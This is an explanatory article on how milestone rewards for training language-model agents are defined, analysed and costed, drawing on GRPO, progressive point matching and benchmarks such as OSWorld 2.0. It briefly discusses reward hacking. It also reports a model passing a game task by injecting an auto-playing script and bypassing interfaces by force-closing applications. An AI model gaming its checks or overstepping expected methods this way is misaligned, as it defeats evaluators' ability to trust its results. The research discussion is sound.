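# Where milestone definitions for agent rewards come from

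## What a milestone reward is and who can define the milestones

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps until it finishes a task or runs out of turns. It might click through a website, fill in forms, run commands or call software tools. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes actions from high-scoring attempts more likely and actions from low-scoring attempts less likely. The agent's learned way of choosing actions is its policy, and the record of everything it observed and did in one attempt is a trajectory.

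The simplest score is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. A milestone reward adds credit when the agent reaches one of a list of intermediate states or results. A person or an automatic procedure draws up the list.

### Why a reward at the end teaches little

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods divide credit among actions, reports that agent attempts last from 10 to more than 100 turns, usually with a single reward at the end. Methods that score whole attempts give every action the same credit. If the agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and the attempt fails, the dozens of sensible turns that follow get the same penalty as the mistake.

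Rare successes cause a further difficulty in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning and that many agent experiments now use. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The advantage of attempt *i*, which determines whether training makes that attempt's actions more or less likely and how strongly, is *A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*), where *R*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, *R̄* the group's average reward, *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards and *ε* a small constant that prevents division by zero. If success earns 1 and failure 0, and one of eight attempts succeeds, the average is 0.125, the success gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every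 advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group, however close some of the attempts came. As *F-GRPO* (2026) points out, the same thing happens when all the attempts succeed.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured the extent of this problem in practice. They used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet. Throughout training, 39 to 47 percent of attempts reached at least one intermediate result but failed the task and received no reward. Fewer than 27 percent succeeded. Under the formula, a failed attempt gets a negative advantage if its group also contains a success, so the paper's conclusion that over 73 percent of attempts gave no learning signal does not quite follow. The share of attempts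 with an advantage near zero is a better measure, and it began close to 100 percent and was still around 55 percent after 150 rounds of training. The remaining signal was also noisy. At the peak, over 40 percent of actions received positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another, although the agent had taken them in identical states.

Milestones can give different rewards to failed attempts that would otherwise score the same. If four milestones are worth a quarter of a point each, and the eight failed attempts reach 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 of them, the best attempt has an advantage of about +1.8 and the two worst about −1.3. Training then moves the policy towards what the best attempt did. Whether this improves the policy depends on whether the milestones lie on the way to the goal.

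Process rewards also give credit partway through an attempt, but they grade every step, usually with a model's judgment of how good the step looks. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to operate phone apps, argues that such grades carry the grader's biases and invite reward hacking, which means earning reward without serving the purpose of the task. An agent can collect credit for steps that execute correctly but don't advance the task. Milestones reward particular events, which are easier to verify than the quality of a step, but someone or something has to choose the events.

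### A list, a checker and a route around both

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, train web agents with milestones that a language model proposes in advance, and they print a table of examples. One of them makes a convenient running example. The task takes place on a copy of GitLab, a website where programmers store and share code. The agent must create a public project called "awesome-llms" and add three users, primer, convexegg and abishek, as members. The model split the task into four milestones:

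1. Open the page for creating a new project.
2. Enter the name "awesome-llms" and set the visibility to public.
3. Finalize the creation of the project.
4. Add the three users on the members page.

This list has no effect until a checker, which may be a program or a model, compares it with what the agent did. The list and the checker are separate components even when the same model writes the list and does the checking. In the GitLab case, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the list before training and judged during training which milestones each attempt had reached. Zheng and colleagues also have a language model write the list, but their checker is a small text encoder. It measures how similar the description of an action is to the description of the next milestone, and gives credit if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

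The milestone list and the checker can each be wrong while the other is right. A careless checker might mark milestone 4 complete when the agent has added only two of the three users, and changing the list would not fix that. A perfect checker might correctly report that the agent never opened the new-project page, even though there was no good reason to require that step. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks with scoring criteria written by people, has audits for two kinds of scoring error. One audit looks for credit that an agent can get without doing the work. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the scoring program checks only the waypoints, an agent can earn the credit with a driving route. The other looks for good work that is marked down, such as when a rigid check penalizes a harmless difference in formatting.

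The two kinds of fault often look the same in training records. When Wang, Gooding and colleagues compared milestones with final results, the checker had marked every milestone as reached in only about 60 percent of successful attempts. They suggest that in the rest, the agent may have missed a milestone specific to the checker or taken another valid path.

An agent with access to a command line could complete the GitLab task without ever opening the new-project page. According to GitLab's documentation, when a programmer uses the command `git push` to send code to a project name that does not exist yet, GitLab creates the project. The project is private by default, but its owner can change the visibility later. The agent would then only have to make the project public and add the three users. The web agents in the experiment could not do this because they act only through a browser.

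How much milestone reward the agent loses by taking the detour depends on the checker's rules. Zheng and colleagues' checker keeps a pointer to the next milestone on the list and gives no credit for milestones reached out of order. With the four GitLab milestones, the pointer would stay at milestone 1 for the whole attempt, so the agent would get the outcome reward for the finished project but no milestone reward.

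### Who can write the list

A person who knows GitLab might describe what must be true at the end instead of the steps: a project named "awesome-llms" exists, it is public, and each of the three users is a member. Milestones that a person writes for a particular task, usually in a benchmark, are called checkpoints. *OSWorld 2.0* has an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, and its scoring program compares them all with the final state in no fixed order, so different solutions can earn full credit. Checkpoints of this kind would give the same credit for using the web form or the command line. But people don't have to write checkpoints this way, and someone who had only ever used the web form could easily write the four steps above.

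People can also write milestones once for a whole environment. Wang, Yan and colleagues base theirs on changes that the software already reports, such as the agent picking up an object or finishing heating it. They describe this as needing no manual annotation, which is true of the individual task, but somebody still had to decide which changes count. The method also requires an environment that reports such changes.

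A planner model can define milestones for a task that no one has solved yet. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the GitLab list from the task instruction, a screenshot of the opening page and a few worked examples. The prompt required exactly four milestones regardless of the task, so looking up an invoice total also gets four. A model in this role is called a teacher model, which is a stronger model that proposes or checks milestones for the agent in training.

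Milestones can also come from demonstrations, using one or more reference trajectories, which are successful attempts by a person or a model. A recording of someone creating "awesome-llms" would contain the four steps and probably some unnecessary ones, so the method needs a rule for telling them apart. *ProgRM* (2025) compares several successful attempts at the same task and keeps the longest sequence of steps that they share in the same order. If only one recording contains a visit to the help pages, the algorithm leaves that visit out. Because a task often has more than one good solution, the algorithm first groups similar attempts and then extracts a separate "recipe" from each group. Recordings of the web form and of the command line should produce two recipes, and the algorithm would score a new attempt against whichever one it completes furthest. It can only extract recipes for routes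 that somebody recorded.

The successful attempts can also come from the agent in training. The attempts behind *ProgRM* came partly from the same base model that its developers later trained. Zheng and colleagues derive milestones from the agent's own attempts during training. Once the agent has solved a task, a language model reduces that attempt to a list of milestones, and it revises the list when the agent later finds a better way. In their example, the agent learns to use a search bar instead of scrolling. An agent that first created "awesome-llms" by a roundabout path through the menus would at first earn credit for following that path. The method is weakest at the start, because a task that the agent has never solved has no list, and those are the tasks on which GRPO's groups of identical failures occur.

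Finally, the agent can set its own intermediate goals as it works. At each turn in *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides whether to keep or switch its current subgoal, states the subgoal in words, and chooses an action. On GitLab, it might write "open the new-project form", keep that subgoal for three turns, and then switch to "add the members". These subgoals are not quite milestones in the sense used so far, because the training objective counts only rewards from the environment and adds nothing when the agent reaches a subgoal. The algorithm uses the subgoals to divide the attempt into stretches, which help it work out which decisions deserve credit. Withholding reward for subgoals makes sense because an agent rewarded for reaching its own subgoals would benefit from choosing easy ones.

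### Coverage, cost and route

We can compare these different sources by asking how much of the training data gets a reward, what it takes to produce the list of milestones, and whether the agent learns any route that works or only the one on the list.

The question about training data has two parts, task coverage and trajectory coverage. Task coverage is the share of training tasks that have a milestone list. Trajectory coverage is the share of useful attempts, including successes by unusual routes, that the milestones credit. A source can do well on one and badly on the other. A planner model can write a list for every training task, but its lists may still miss a large share of the good attempts. Early in training, lists from the agent's own successes fit what the agent does but are missing for the hardest tasks. Task coverage can be found by counting the tasks with lists. Trajectory coverage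 is harder to establish, and the evidence for it comes from measurements of milestone quality, which compare the milestones each attempt reached with its final result. These measurements are affected by the checker's mistakes as well as the list's.

Cost includes annotators' hours, fees for calls to a teacher model, and computing time for the attempts needed to get a first success. It also includes running the checker. A planner model writes the list of milestones for a task once, but a model used as the checker has to judge every new attempt at that task throughout training. The evidence on cost comes mostly from benchmark builders' records of how they wrote their checkpoints and from the computing budgets that researchers report for training runs.

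An agent rewarded for milestones may learn to reach the goal by any route that completes the task, or only by the annotated route, which is the one the milestone list describes. Success rates give little evidence of which it has learned, because an agent that can create a project only through the web form will score perfectly on every test where the form is available. Theory can establish when extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged and when they may shift it, and Wang, Gooding and colleagues state that the classical guarantee does not hold for their method. Tests of behaviour give better evidence if they block the annotated route or record which route the agent takes when several are open. Case histories of trained systems add some evidence on whether agents keep to the strategies their designers had in mind.

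Training experiments provide evidence on all three questions, but less directly than their headline scores suggest. Most compare a milestone reward with an outcome reward, which can show that a list of milestones helped but not whether a list from a different source would have helped more. Testing that requires keeping the agent, tasks and checker the same and changing only the source of the list. Most of these experiments also use small open models, of roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters, so their success rates help compare reward designs but don't show what the best current agents can do.

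## What theory says about rewarding a fixed list of milestones

An agent in training maximizes its total reward, which includes milestone rewards. If two routes lead to the goal and only one passes through the listed milestones, the agent may settle on that route even if it is worse, because it gives more total reward.

### Two routes to the same goal

Suppose an agent has to file an expense claim. A developer has listed four milestones for the company's web form: open the form, enter the amount, attach the receipt, and open the review page. The agent gets a reward of 1 for success and 0.1 for each milestone. If it uses the form, it always reaches all four milestones, but the final submission succeeds only 60 percent of the time. Its expected reward is 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.0. The agent can also email the claim to the accounts office, which works 80 percent of the time. Emailing the claim reaches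 only one milestone, attaching the receipt, so the expected reward is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Training will push the agent towards the form, although the form fails twice as often as email.

With an outcome reward alone, the email earns more reward on average than the form if its success rate is above 60 percent. The form reaches three more milestones, worth 0.3 in total, so rewarding milestones as well raises that threshold to 90 percent.

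In this example each milestone is rewarded only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus stops an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but can still change which trajectories the agent prefers. Repeated bonuses are worse. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) describe a case where the goal gives a reward of 10 and an intermediate state gives 100 on every visit, so the agent stays at the intermediate state forever. They also trained agents on a small Pac-Man game. After 2,500 practice games, an agent that earned a point for each food pellet won 98.4 percent of the time. An agent that also earned a point for every move it survived won 12.9 percent, because it concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating.

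Developers accept these risks because intermediate rewards can greatly speed up learning. After 1,000 games, the Pac-Man agent with food rewards won 78 percent of the time, and one with rewards only for winning and losing won 0.6 percent. Zhai and colleagues explain the difference using value iteration, an algorithm that estimates how much reward lies ahead of each state. In each round, information about a reward spreads one step further back from where the agent collects it. If only the goal gives a reward and the start is 8 steps away, the agent needs 8 rounds before its estimates can guide it from the start. Subgoals that divide the same path into stretches of at most 3 steps reduce this to 3 rounds.

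The proofs cover predictable environments and subgoals the agent can reach only once per attempt. The agent still finds the shortest path if every path runs through the same subgoals in the same order. If different paths have different subgoals, the agent can learn faster but may settle on a longer path.

An older method, potential-based shaping, adds rewards without this side effect. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that the best policies stay the same if the added reward is the discounted change in some score of the state, *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*). For attempts of finite length, the score must also be zero wherever an attempt can end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. Many implementations break these conditions. Wang, Gooding and colleagues, for example, leave out the discount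 *γ* and train their estimate of final success separately. They report that larger weights on the milestone reward lowered the success rate.

### Progressive point matching

The condition about endings is a problem for milestone rewards because it would take away everything a failed attempt had earned. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, drop that condition and look for another way to preserve the best policy. They developed the method for language models that solve math problems, where a milestone might be a lemma or an intermediate value from a reference solution.

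Let the reference solution contain *n* points, the last of which is the goal, and let *s* be the set of points an attempt has reached so far. The progress measure *φ*(*s*) is the number of points in *s*. The reward for each segment of the attempt, such as one turn, is the increase in that number, *φ*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *φ*(*s*ₜ). If an attempt has reached two points after its first segment, two after its second and four after its third, the rewards are 2, 0 and 2.

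So far this is an ordinary milestone reward, with the same bias towards the annotated route. To correct the bias, Fu and colleagues arrange the points in a graph, with an arrow from one point to another if the first is a prerequisite of the second. Under a rule they call shortcutting, a point counts as reached once the agent has reached all the points that depend on it. The rule works backwards through the graph, so an agent that reaches the goal gets credit for every point, including those it never visited.

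In the expense example, opening the form comes before entering the amount and attaching the receipt, and both come before the review page. A successful email now earns 1 for the goal and 0.4 for the four milestones, although the agent never opened the form. A failed email still earns 0.1. The expected reward for emailing is therefore 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.14. The expected reward for using the form is still 1.0, because that route already collected all four milestones, so emailing, the better route, now has the higher expected reward.

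### When the best policy stays the same

If some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, then the best policies under progressive point matching are exactly those that are best under an outcome reward (Proposition 4.1 in the paper).

To prove this, we add up the rewards for an attempt. Each reward is a difference between two values of *φ*, so the intermediate values cancel. An attempt starts with no points, so the total is *φ*(*s*_T), the number of points at the end, which is at most *n*. With shortcutting, the total equals *n* whenever the agent reaches the goal. It can't equal *n* otherwise, because the goal is one of the *n* points. A policy's expected total is therefore *n* only if it reaches the goal with probability 1. An outcome reward has the same best policies, since a policy that always succeeds can't be improved on.

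The guarantee depends on the assumption that some policy always succeeds. No policy does in the expense example, so the proposition does not apply, and the email had a higher expected reward than the form only because it was much more reliable. If the email succeeded 65 percent of the time instead of 80, its expected reward would fall to 0.65 × 1.4 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.945. The form would again have the higher expected reward, at 1.0, even though the email would still be more reliable.

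The remaining bias comes from failed attempts, which keep 0.4 with the form but only 0.1 with email. Shortcutting equalizes what successful attempts earn but leaves this difference in place, so email must succeed more than about 69 percent of the time to earn the higher average reward, down from 90 percent under the plain list. When email's success rate is between 60 and 69 percent, the agent still learns the wrong route. To close this gap completely, we would have to give every failed attempt the same reward, and then we could no longer use the total reward to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

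The proposition also covers only the best policies. If the agent had a third route that never failed, taking it would earn the maximum of 1.4 and the guarantee would hold. But an agent that had not yet discovered this route would still have to choose between the form and the email, and could choose wrongly.

The assumption is more natural for math than for most agent tasks. Fu and colleagues study settings where the same action always has the same effect and the model can see the whole state. If a math problem has a correct solution that fits in the available space, a policy that always writes that solution will always succeed. A web agent can't see the site's database, and a page may fail to load whatever the agent does.

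Length limits can break the assumption even in math. Fu and colleagues say that with a very small budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), the model can't finish the task, so the best it can do is collect points. With a medium budget, it may guess at an answer to finish in time. They expect completing the task to be the best policy, as in the proposition, only when the budget is long. They place their synthetic tasks in the long-budget group and their harder math tasks in the other two, so the guarantee does not cover those math tasks.

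Their procedure for building the graph weakens the guarantee in another way. The proof requires the goal to credit every earlier point, but they prompt a language model to draw the graph and instruct it not to let a final answer credit "specific derivations, constructions, case analyses, or impossibility arguments". This is probably to stop a lucky guess from earning credit for reasoning the policy never did. In the prompt's worked example, which has ten points, the final answer credits eight of the other nine, directly or through a chain. No other point credits the ninth, which states that the inequality must hold for all positive integers, so a correct solution that never states this would score 9 out of 10. The highest-scoring policies would still reach the right answer, but they would also have to include this statement from the reference.

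Finally, the method assumes that progress is permanent. This holds for mathematical proofs, since a lemma stays proved even if the next idea fails. But an agent can create a project on GitLab and delete it a few turns later, and a reward that counts every milestone ever reached would still give it credit for creating the project.

### How many milestones to use

Developers can choose how closely the agent should follow the reference by changing the number of reference points. Fu and colleagues argue that if every token of the reference solution adds a point, training approximates imitation. Training reduces to an ordinary outcome reward if the final answer is the only point. With a number of points in between, the agent has to reach certain results but can find its own way from one to the next.

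The paper gives the goal no more weight than any milestone. In the expense example, if the four milestones and the goal are worth one point each, the form earns 4 + 0.6 = 4.6. With shortcutting, the email at 80 percent success earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, less than the form. The table gives the success rate that the email needs under different rewards. In the last row, the web form has 20 milestones and a failed email reaches five of them.

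| Reward | Success rate at which the email beats the form |
|---|---|
| Success only | Above 60% |
| Success 1, four milestones at 0.1 | Above 90% |
| The same, with shortcutting | Above 69% |
| Goal and four milestones at 1 each | Never |
| The same, with shortcutting | Above 90% |
| Goal and 20 milestones at 1 each, with shortcutting | Above 97.5% |

Without shortcutting, an email that never failed would earn only 2 points, while the form would earn 4.6. The proposition protects against this case because shortcutting raises that email's reward to 5. For routes that sometimes fail, however, the more milestones are added, the less likely the agent is to leave the reference.

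This happens because each new milestone adds to the total that a failed attempt can keep. If the developer divided a fixed total of 0.4 among 20 milestones instead of four, the email would still need only about 69 percent. So where a reward falls between imitation and outcome training depends more on the total weight of the milestones relative to success than on the density of the list. In most of their experiments, Fu and colleagues add the outcome reward to the progress reward, which moves the balance back towards success. If we scale the five-point measure from 0 to 1 and add 1 for success, the email needs about 73 percent instead of 90.

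### How much milestones strengthen the signal

The paper's other main theoretical result, Theorem 5.1, is about how fast the model learns. Each batch of attempts gives an estimate of how the model's parameters should change, and this estimate varies by chance from batch to batch. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the average estimate divided by its standard deviation. When the ratio is low, training needs many attempts to find the right direction for the change.

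The theorem assumes that a task has *n* points and that the agent reaches each one with the same probability *p* once it has reached the prerequisites. Under an outcome reward, the signal-to-noise ratio then shrinks in proportion to *p* to the power *n*/2, because the agent succeeds only if it reaches all *n* points, which happens with probability *pⁿ*. For an event this rare, the average is *pⁿ* and the standard deviation is close to the square root of *pⁿ*, so their ratio is close to *p* to the power *n*/2.

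With *p* = 0.8, this quantity is about 0.11 for a task with 20 points and 0.01 for one with 40. Because noise falls only with the square root of the number of attempts, the longer task needs about 87 times as many attempts for an equally clear signal.

Progressive point matching avoids this exponential decline. If each attempt gets a single reward for the fraction of points it reached, the ratio falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, as long as success at different points is not too strongly correlated. A task with twice as many points then needs about twice as many attempts. If each turn gets its own reward, the ratio is proportional to the average number of points an attempt reaches, divided by the standard deviation of that number.

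How this ratio changes with length depends on the shape of the graph. When the points are independent, as in separate arithmetic puzzles, the ratio grows with √*n*, so longer tasks give a clearer signal. When each point requires the one before it, the ratio stays about constant. An agent with *p* = 0.8 completes about four points on average, whether the chain has 40 points or 400. It gets a usable signal about the early points and almost none about the late ones until *p* rises.

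The worst case in the paper is a "dandelion" graph, a short chain followed by many points that all depend on its end. A website would have this shape if the agent had to complete several login steps before filling in hundreds of separate records. Most attempts earn almost nothing and a few earn a great deal, and the ratio falls to about 1/√*n* even with a reward for each turn.

In Fu and colleagues' training runs on synthetic tasks, the advantage over outcome rewards grew with length, as the theorem predicts. But the theorem assumes that the agent works on one listed point per turn and can reach the goal only by reaching every point. An agent that emails the expense claim does not fit this description. The theorem therefore shows how much a milestone list helps when the listed route is the only one, and Proposition 4.1 addresses what happens when there are others. The theorem also assumes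 that the checker makes no errors. With real lists, agents can take other routes, checkers make errors, or both, since many of the successful attempts that Wang, Gooding and colleagues recorded lacked credit for at least one milestone.

### Ordered lists, unordered sets and graphs

A list can also restrict the agent by giving credit only in a certain order. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) compares three reward designs that give the agent different amounts of freedom in a Minecraft-like game. The agent has to build a bridge, either an iron one by gathering wood and iron and using a factory, or a rope one by gathering wood and grass and using a toolshed. A sequential plan fixes one order, such as wood, iron, factory. A partial-order plan records only the prerequisites, so the agent may gather wood and iron in either order before using the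 factory. The most permissive design accepts every partial-order plan, so the agent may build either kind of bridge.

They prove that the best policy under the full set of plans is at least as good as the best under any single partial-order plan, which is at least as good as the best under one of that plan's fixed sequences. This holds because each design allows everything the stricter one allows. In this setup the agent has to complete an accepted plan to finish the task, so omitting a route hurts the agent far more than losing a few milestone bonuses would.

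One experiment shows how much restricting an agent to a single plan can hurt its performance. The agent could finish by collecting either gold or a gem, and the gem was quicker from one starting position. The agent with all the plans collected the gem in 60 steps. An agent restricted to reaching the gold by a rope bridge needed 63 steps, and one restricted to an iron bridge had not learned to finish after 10 million training steps.

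Even the full set of plans contains only routes that the designer's vocabulary can express. Varricchione and colleagues prove that using the full set does not worsen the best achievable result if a best possible policy passes through all the events of some plan in an order the plan allows. If the vocabulary has no word for grass, no plan can include the rope bridge, and the proof does not apply. Agents also took longer to train with permissive designs in all three of the paper's tasks, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of available actions.

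Benchmarks for language-model agents often arrange a task's milestones in a single graph. In an example from *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a user asks an agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent must turn on the service and look up the contact, in either order, before sending the message. *CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of tasks on phones and desktop computers, also arranges checkpoints in a graph because an agent can often reorder steps without harming the result.

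A graph like this allows different orders but not necessarily different methods. The text-message example requires a call to the contact-search tool. An agent that found the number in an old message instead would miss that milestone, even if the text arrived. To accept both methods, the graph would need an explicit alternative or a milestone that describes what the agent must find out rather than which tool it must use.

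An unordered set of milestones lets an agent complete them in any order. This suits conditions on the final state, like the checkpoints in *OSWorld 2.0*, but works less well for steps along a route. The agent can collect the easy milestones and never do the hard one that connects them, and the set doesn't specify which milestones a later result makes unnecessary.

Two systems can also use the same graph in opposite ways. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for evaluating agents, lets an action complete a milestone only after the agent has completed all the prerequisites, to prevent out-of-order credit and reward gaming. Shortcutting instead treats a later result as evidence that the agent no longer needs the earlier ones.

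Suppose the agent in the GitLab detour creates the project from the command line, makes it public and adds the three users, but the checker recognizes only the last of the four listed milestones. An ordered list gives no milestone credit, as with Zheng and colleagues' pointer. An unordered set gives credit for one milestone. If each milestone is a prerequisite of the next, a gated graph gives no credit, while a graph with shortcutting gives credit for all four.

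A gate makes sense when the prerequisites are necessary, but if the agent might have found a way around them, shortcutting makes sense instead. Shi and colleagues try to limit the list to necessary milestones by having a language model write several plans for each task and keeping only the milestones that appear in more than half of the plans. But if three of five plans for the GitLab task used the web form, the form's steps would be kept, and the gate would block credit for an agent that used the command line.

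## How people write checkpoints and what they cost

Benchmark builders publish the most detailed accounts of how people write checkpoints, because readers need to know what a score measures. Some builders mark points that an agent should pass during a task, and others inspect the files, records and settings that the agent leaves when it stops.

### Marking points along a route

In *LlamaTouch* (2024), a testbed for phone agents, an annotator marks checkpoints on the screens of a recorded task. Software has already numbered every button, text box and other element on each screen. The annotator picks the elements that show the agent is on course and chooses how strictly to match each one. If the task is to empty a shopping cart on Best Buy, the annotator picks the text box containing "Your cart is empty" and requires an exact match. *LlamaTouch* calls a screen marked in this way an "essential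 state".

Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) did something similar for live websites in *WebCanvas*. They took 780 tasks from an older dataset and looked for each task's "key nodes", the steps that no agent can avoid. One task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. An agent can start from the home page or a search engine, and it can filter by genre before or after sorting by popularity. Pan and colleagues reason that it must still open the page of upcoming films, apply the filter and sort the list, so they give the task three key nodes.

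The annotators were several of the researchers and five computer science undergraduates. Their procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Do the task in a browser while a plug-in records each click and input, with a screenshot.
2. Go through the recording and decide which actions are necessary for completing the task.
3. If the result of a necessary action shows in the page's address, check the address. For a search on Yelp for parking with free wi-fi, the check looks for "WiFi.free" in the address.
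4. If the result does not show there, check the button or field that the agent used.
5. Choose between an exact match, a match on part of the text, and a language model's judgment of whether the meaning is the same.
6. Have two other team members review the key nodes.

Checking the address makes a key node less dependent on the route, since an agent gets the same credit whether it ticks the wi-fi box or types the filtered address directly. The decision in step 2 is harder because the annotator has just done the task one way and must now work out what every other way would have in common with it. An agent could read the full list of upcoming films and pick out the best-rated adventure films itself, without using the filter or the sort. Its answer would be correct, but it would still fail because a task counts as complete only if the agent reaches every key node. Pan and colleagues acknowledge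 that annotators can miss valid paths and that the checks then penalize correct work.

Of the 780 tasks, 96 no longer worked on the live sites. The team dropped another 142, or 21 percent of the working tasks, because the task was ambiguous or its key nodes were too hard to define. The remaining 542 tasks have 4.5 key nodes each on average. They are probably easier than usual to describe with a single list of key nodes, since unavoidable steps are hardest to find in tasks with many different solutions.

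### Scoring what the agent leaves behind

On a live website, benchmark builders can see the pages an agent visits but not the site's database. The last page alone is often not enough to tell whether the agent completed the task. Pan and colleagues found that reaching the final key node proved completion in only 46 of their 104 test tasks.

A team can avoid this problem by running its own copies of websites. *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, uses 31 sites that its team built or installed, including an email service, a bank and an expense system. When the agent stops, the scoring program checks the data stored on these sites and the files the agent has produced against the checkpoints. Some other 2026 benchmarks still check the path the agent takes, including WindowsWorld, which evaluates the process of working across professional applications, and A3, which uses essential states on Android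 phones.

A small group of trained annotators produced about 90 percent of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Each annotator took a task from the first idea to the finished scoring program. They learned the software from tutorials and documentation, wrote the instruction, prepared the input files and specified the expected final state. A second annotator then checked for problems such as ambiguous scoring criteria.

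The checkpoints divide the expected final state into parts with different weights. In a September 2026 talk about *OSWorld 2.0*, Mengqi Yuan, who co-led the project, said the weights reflect how important and difficult each piece of information is. Entering a name correctly might earn a little credit, while getting the task's central fact right earns much more. The program scores each checkpoint independently, so an agent that makes an early mistake can still earn credit for later parts.

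Most checkpoints are programs that compare a stored value or a file with the correct one. Some qualities are hard to check with a program, such as whether an email suits its context, so a language model answers yes-or-no questions about the result. The model's answers determine 11.53 percent of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task. The team tested each question on correct results and similar-looking incorrect ones before accepting it.

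The team then validated each task in three stages. First, a coding agent wrote tests of the scoring rules and the expected solutions. Next, two people independently completed the whole task and checked that the instruction was solvable and that the checkpoints covered the main work with sensible weights. Finally, several of the strongest available models attempted the task, and the team looked for solutions that the annotator had not anticipated. If a check marked down good work, the team loosened the check when it could define the range of acceptable results. If it couldn't, the team tightened the instruction or removed the task.

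Model attempts improve trajectory coverage because annotators no longer have to imagine every other route. However, they reveal only the routes that current models take, and using them means that the finished checkpoints are not purely human work. The team was less successful when it asked a language model to propose entire tasks. The proposals often had unrealistic files, strung together unrelated operations, or failed to allow for other valid solutions, so the team used them only as a source of ideas.

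### Early guidance and freedom of route

End-state checkpoints can give no credit until late in a run. In one long run in *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent had to claim travel costs for a conference and a talk. It reached the relevant part of the reimbursement policy at step 9, opened two of the accommodation receipts around step 100, found the user's employee number in an old claim at step 139 and compared the charges with bank records at step 249. It began to fill in the new claim at step 290, submitted it at step 492 and scored 0.76 out of 1. If it had stopped at step 289, the expense system would have contained no new claim to score, although the agent had already found most of the information it needed.

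Path checkpoints could have given credit for opening the receipts or finding the employee number. They would have distinguished this attempt from one that never got past the inbox, and training needs such differences when no attempt succeeds. But the credit would also have depended on visiting particular screens. An agent that checked the charges against a downloaded bank statement would have missed a checkpoint for opening the bank's website.

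The four-step GitLab list gives too little credit for using the command line, but it does score an agent that fills in the whole form without submitting it higher than one that does nothing. Checkpoints that test only the finished project would give both agents zero.

End-state checkpoints still give far more information than a single pass or fail. MiniMax M3, one of the weaker models in the benchmark's tests, fully completed 5 of the 108 tasks but earned some credit on 59. Checkpoints therefore reduced the share of its runs that scored zero from 95 percent to 45 percent. For the stronger GPT-5.5, 19 percent of runs scored zero with checkpoints. So the weaker agent, which had more to learn, was also more likely to get no signal. Each task was run only once, so these figures don't show how often a whole GRPO group would score zero. The problem should shrink as agents improve. The best model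 in the paper completed 20.6 percent of tasks, and by September, according to the talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Fable 5.1 had passed 45 percent.

The same tests are evidence that end-state checkpoints allow different routes. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, programming interfaces and files in 77 of the 108 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 15, and more often used the visible interface or a mixture of the two. Both averaged 0.495. If the checkpoints had required clicking buttons and opening pages, GPT-5.5 would probably have scored lower for the same results.

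This freedom includes routes that a user might object to. In about a third of those two models' runs, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by changing system settings or forcing applications to close. In a task that involved playing Chrome's dinosaur game, GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by inserting into the page a script that read the pixels and played the game automatically. The benchmark has separate safety checks for some kinds of damage, such as leaked credentials, but these may not affect the completion score.

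An end-state checkpoint can enforce a method only if the method leaves a trace in the end state. In another task, a video tutorial explained how to animate a presentation with editable objects. GPT-5.5 instead inserted ready-made images of each frame and lost credit because the file did not contain the objects. If the user cared which menu the agent had opened, an end-state checkpoint could not enforce that, because the choice of menu would leave no trace in the file.

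### Hours and prices

Published figures for annotation time cover different amounts of work and rarely separate time spent on checkpoints from time spent on the rest of the task. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark that simulates a software company and gives partial credit for checkpoints, took about 3,000 person-hours to build, including the simulated company and 175 tasks. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that the university group behind both OSWorld benchmarks spent more than 400 hours checking the first version's 369 tasks before its release in April 2024. Most of those tasks take a person a few minutes.

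Yu (2026), who supervised the project, says the second version took more than a year and over 20 people. As part of the validation, two people completed each of the 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, so this stage probably took around 350 hours. The validation also included attempts by models. In the benchmark's main results, an attempt cost about $25 on average with GPT-5.5 and $72 with Claude Opus 4.8, so running both models once on every task would cost more than $10,000.

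*ORCA* (2026) reports both hours and pay. It is a benchmark for translating data science code, not for agents, but writing and verifying tasks is similar work in both cases. Its annotators had 5 to 10 years of professional experience and earned $24 an hour. A project-level task took about 1.5 hours to write and another hour to verify. The whole benchmark took about 1,400 hours, which would cost about $34,000 at that rate.

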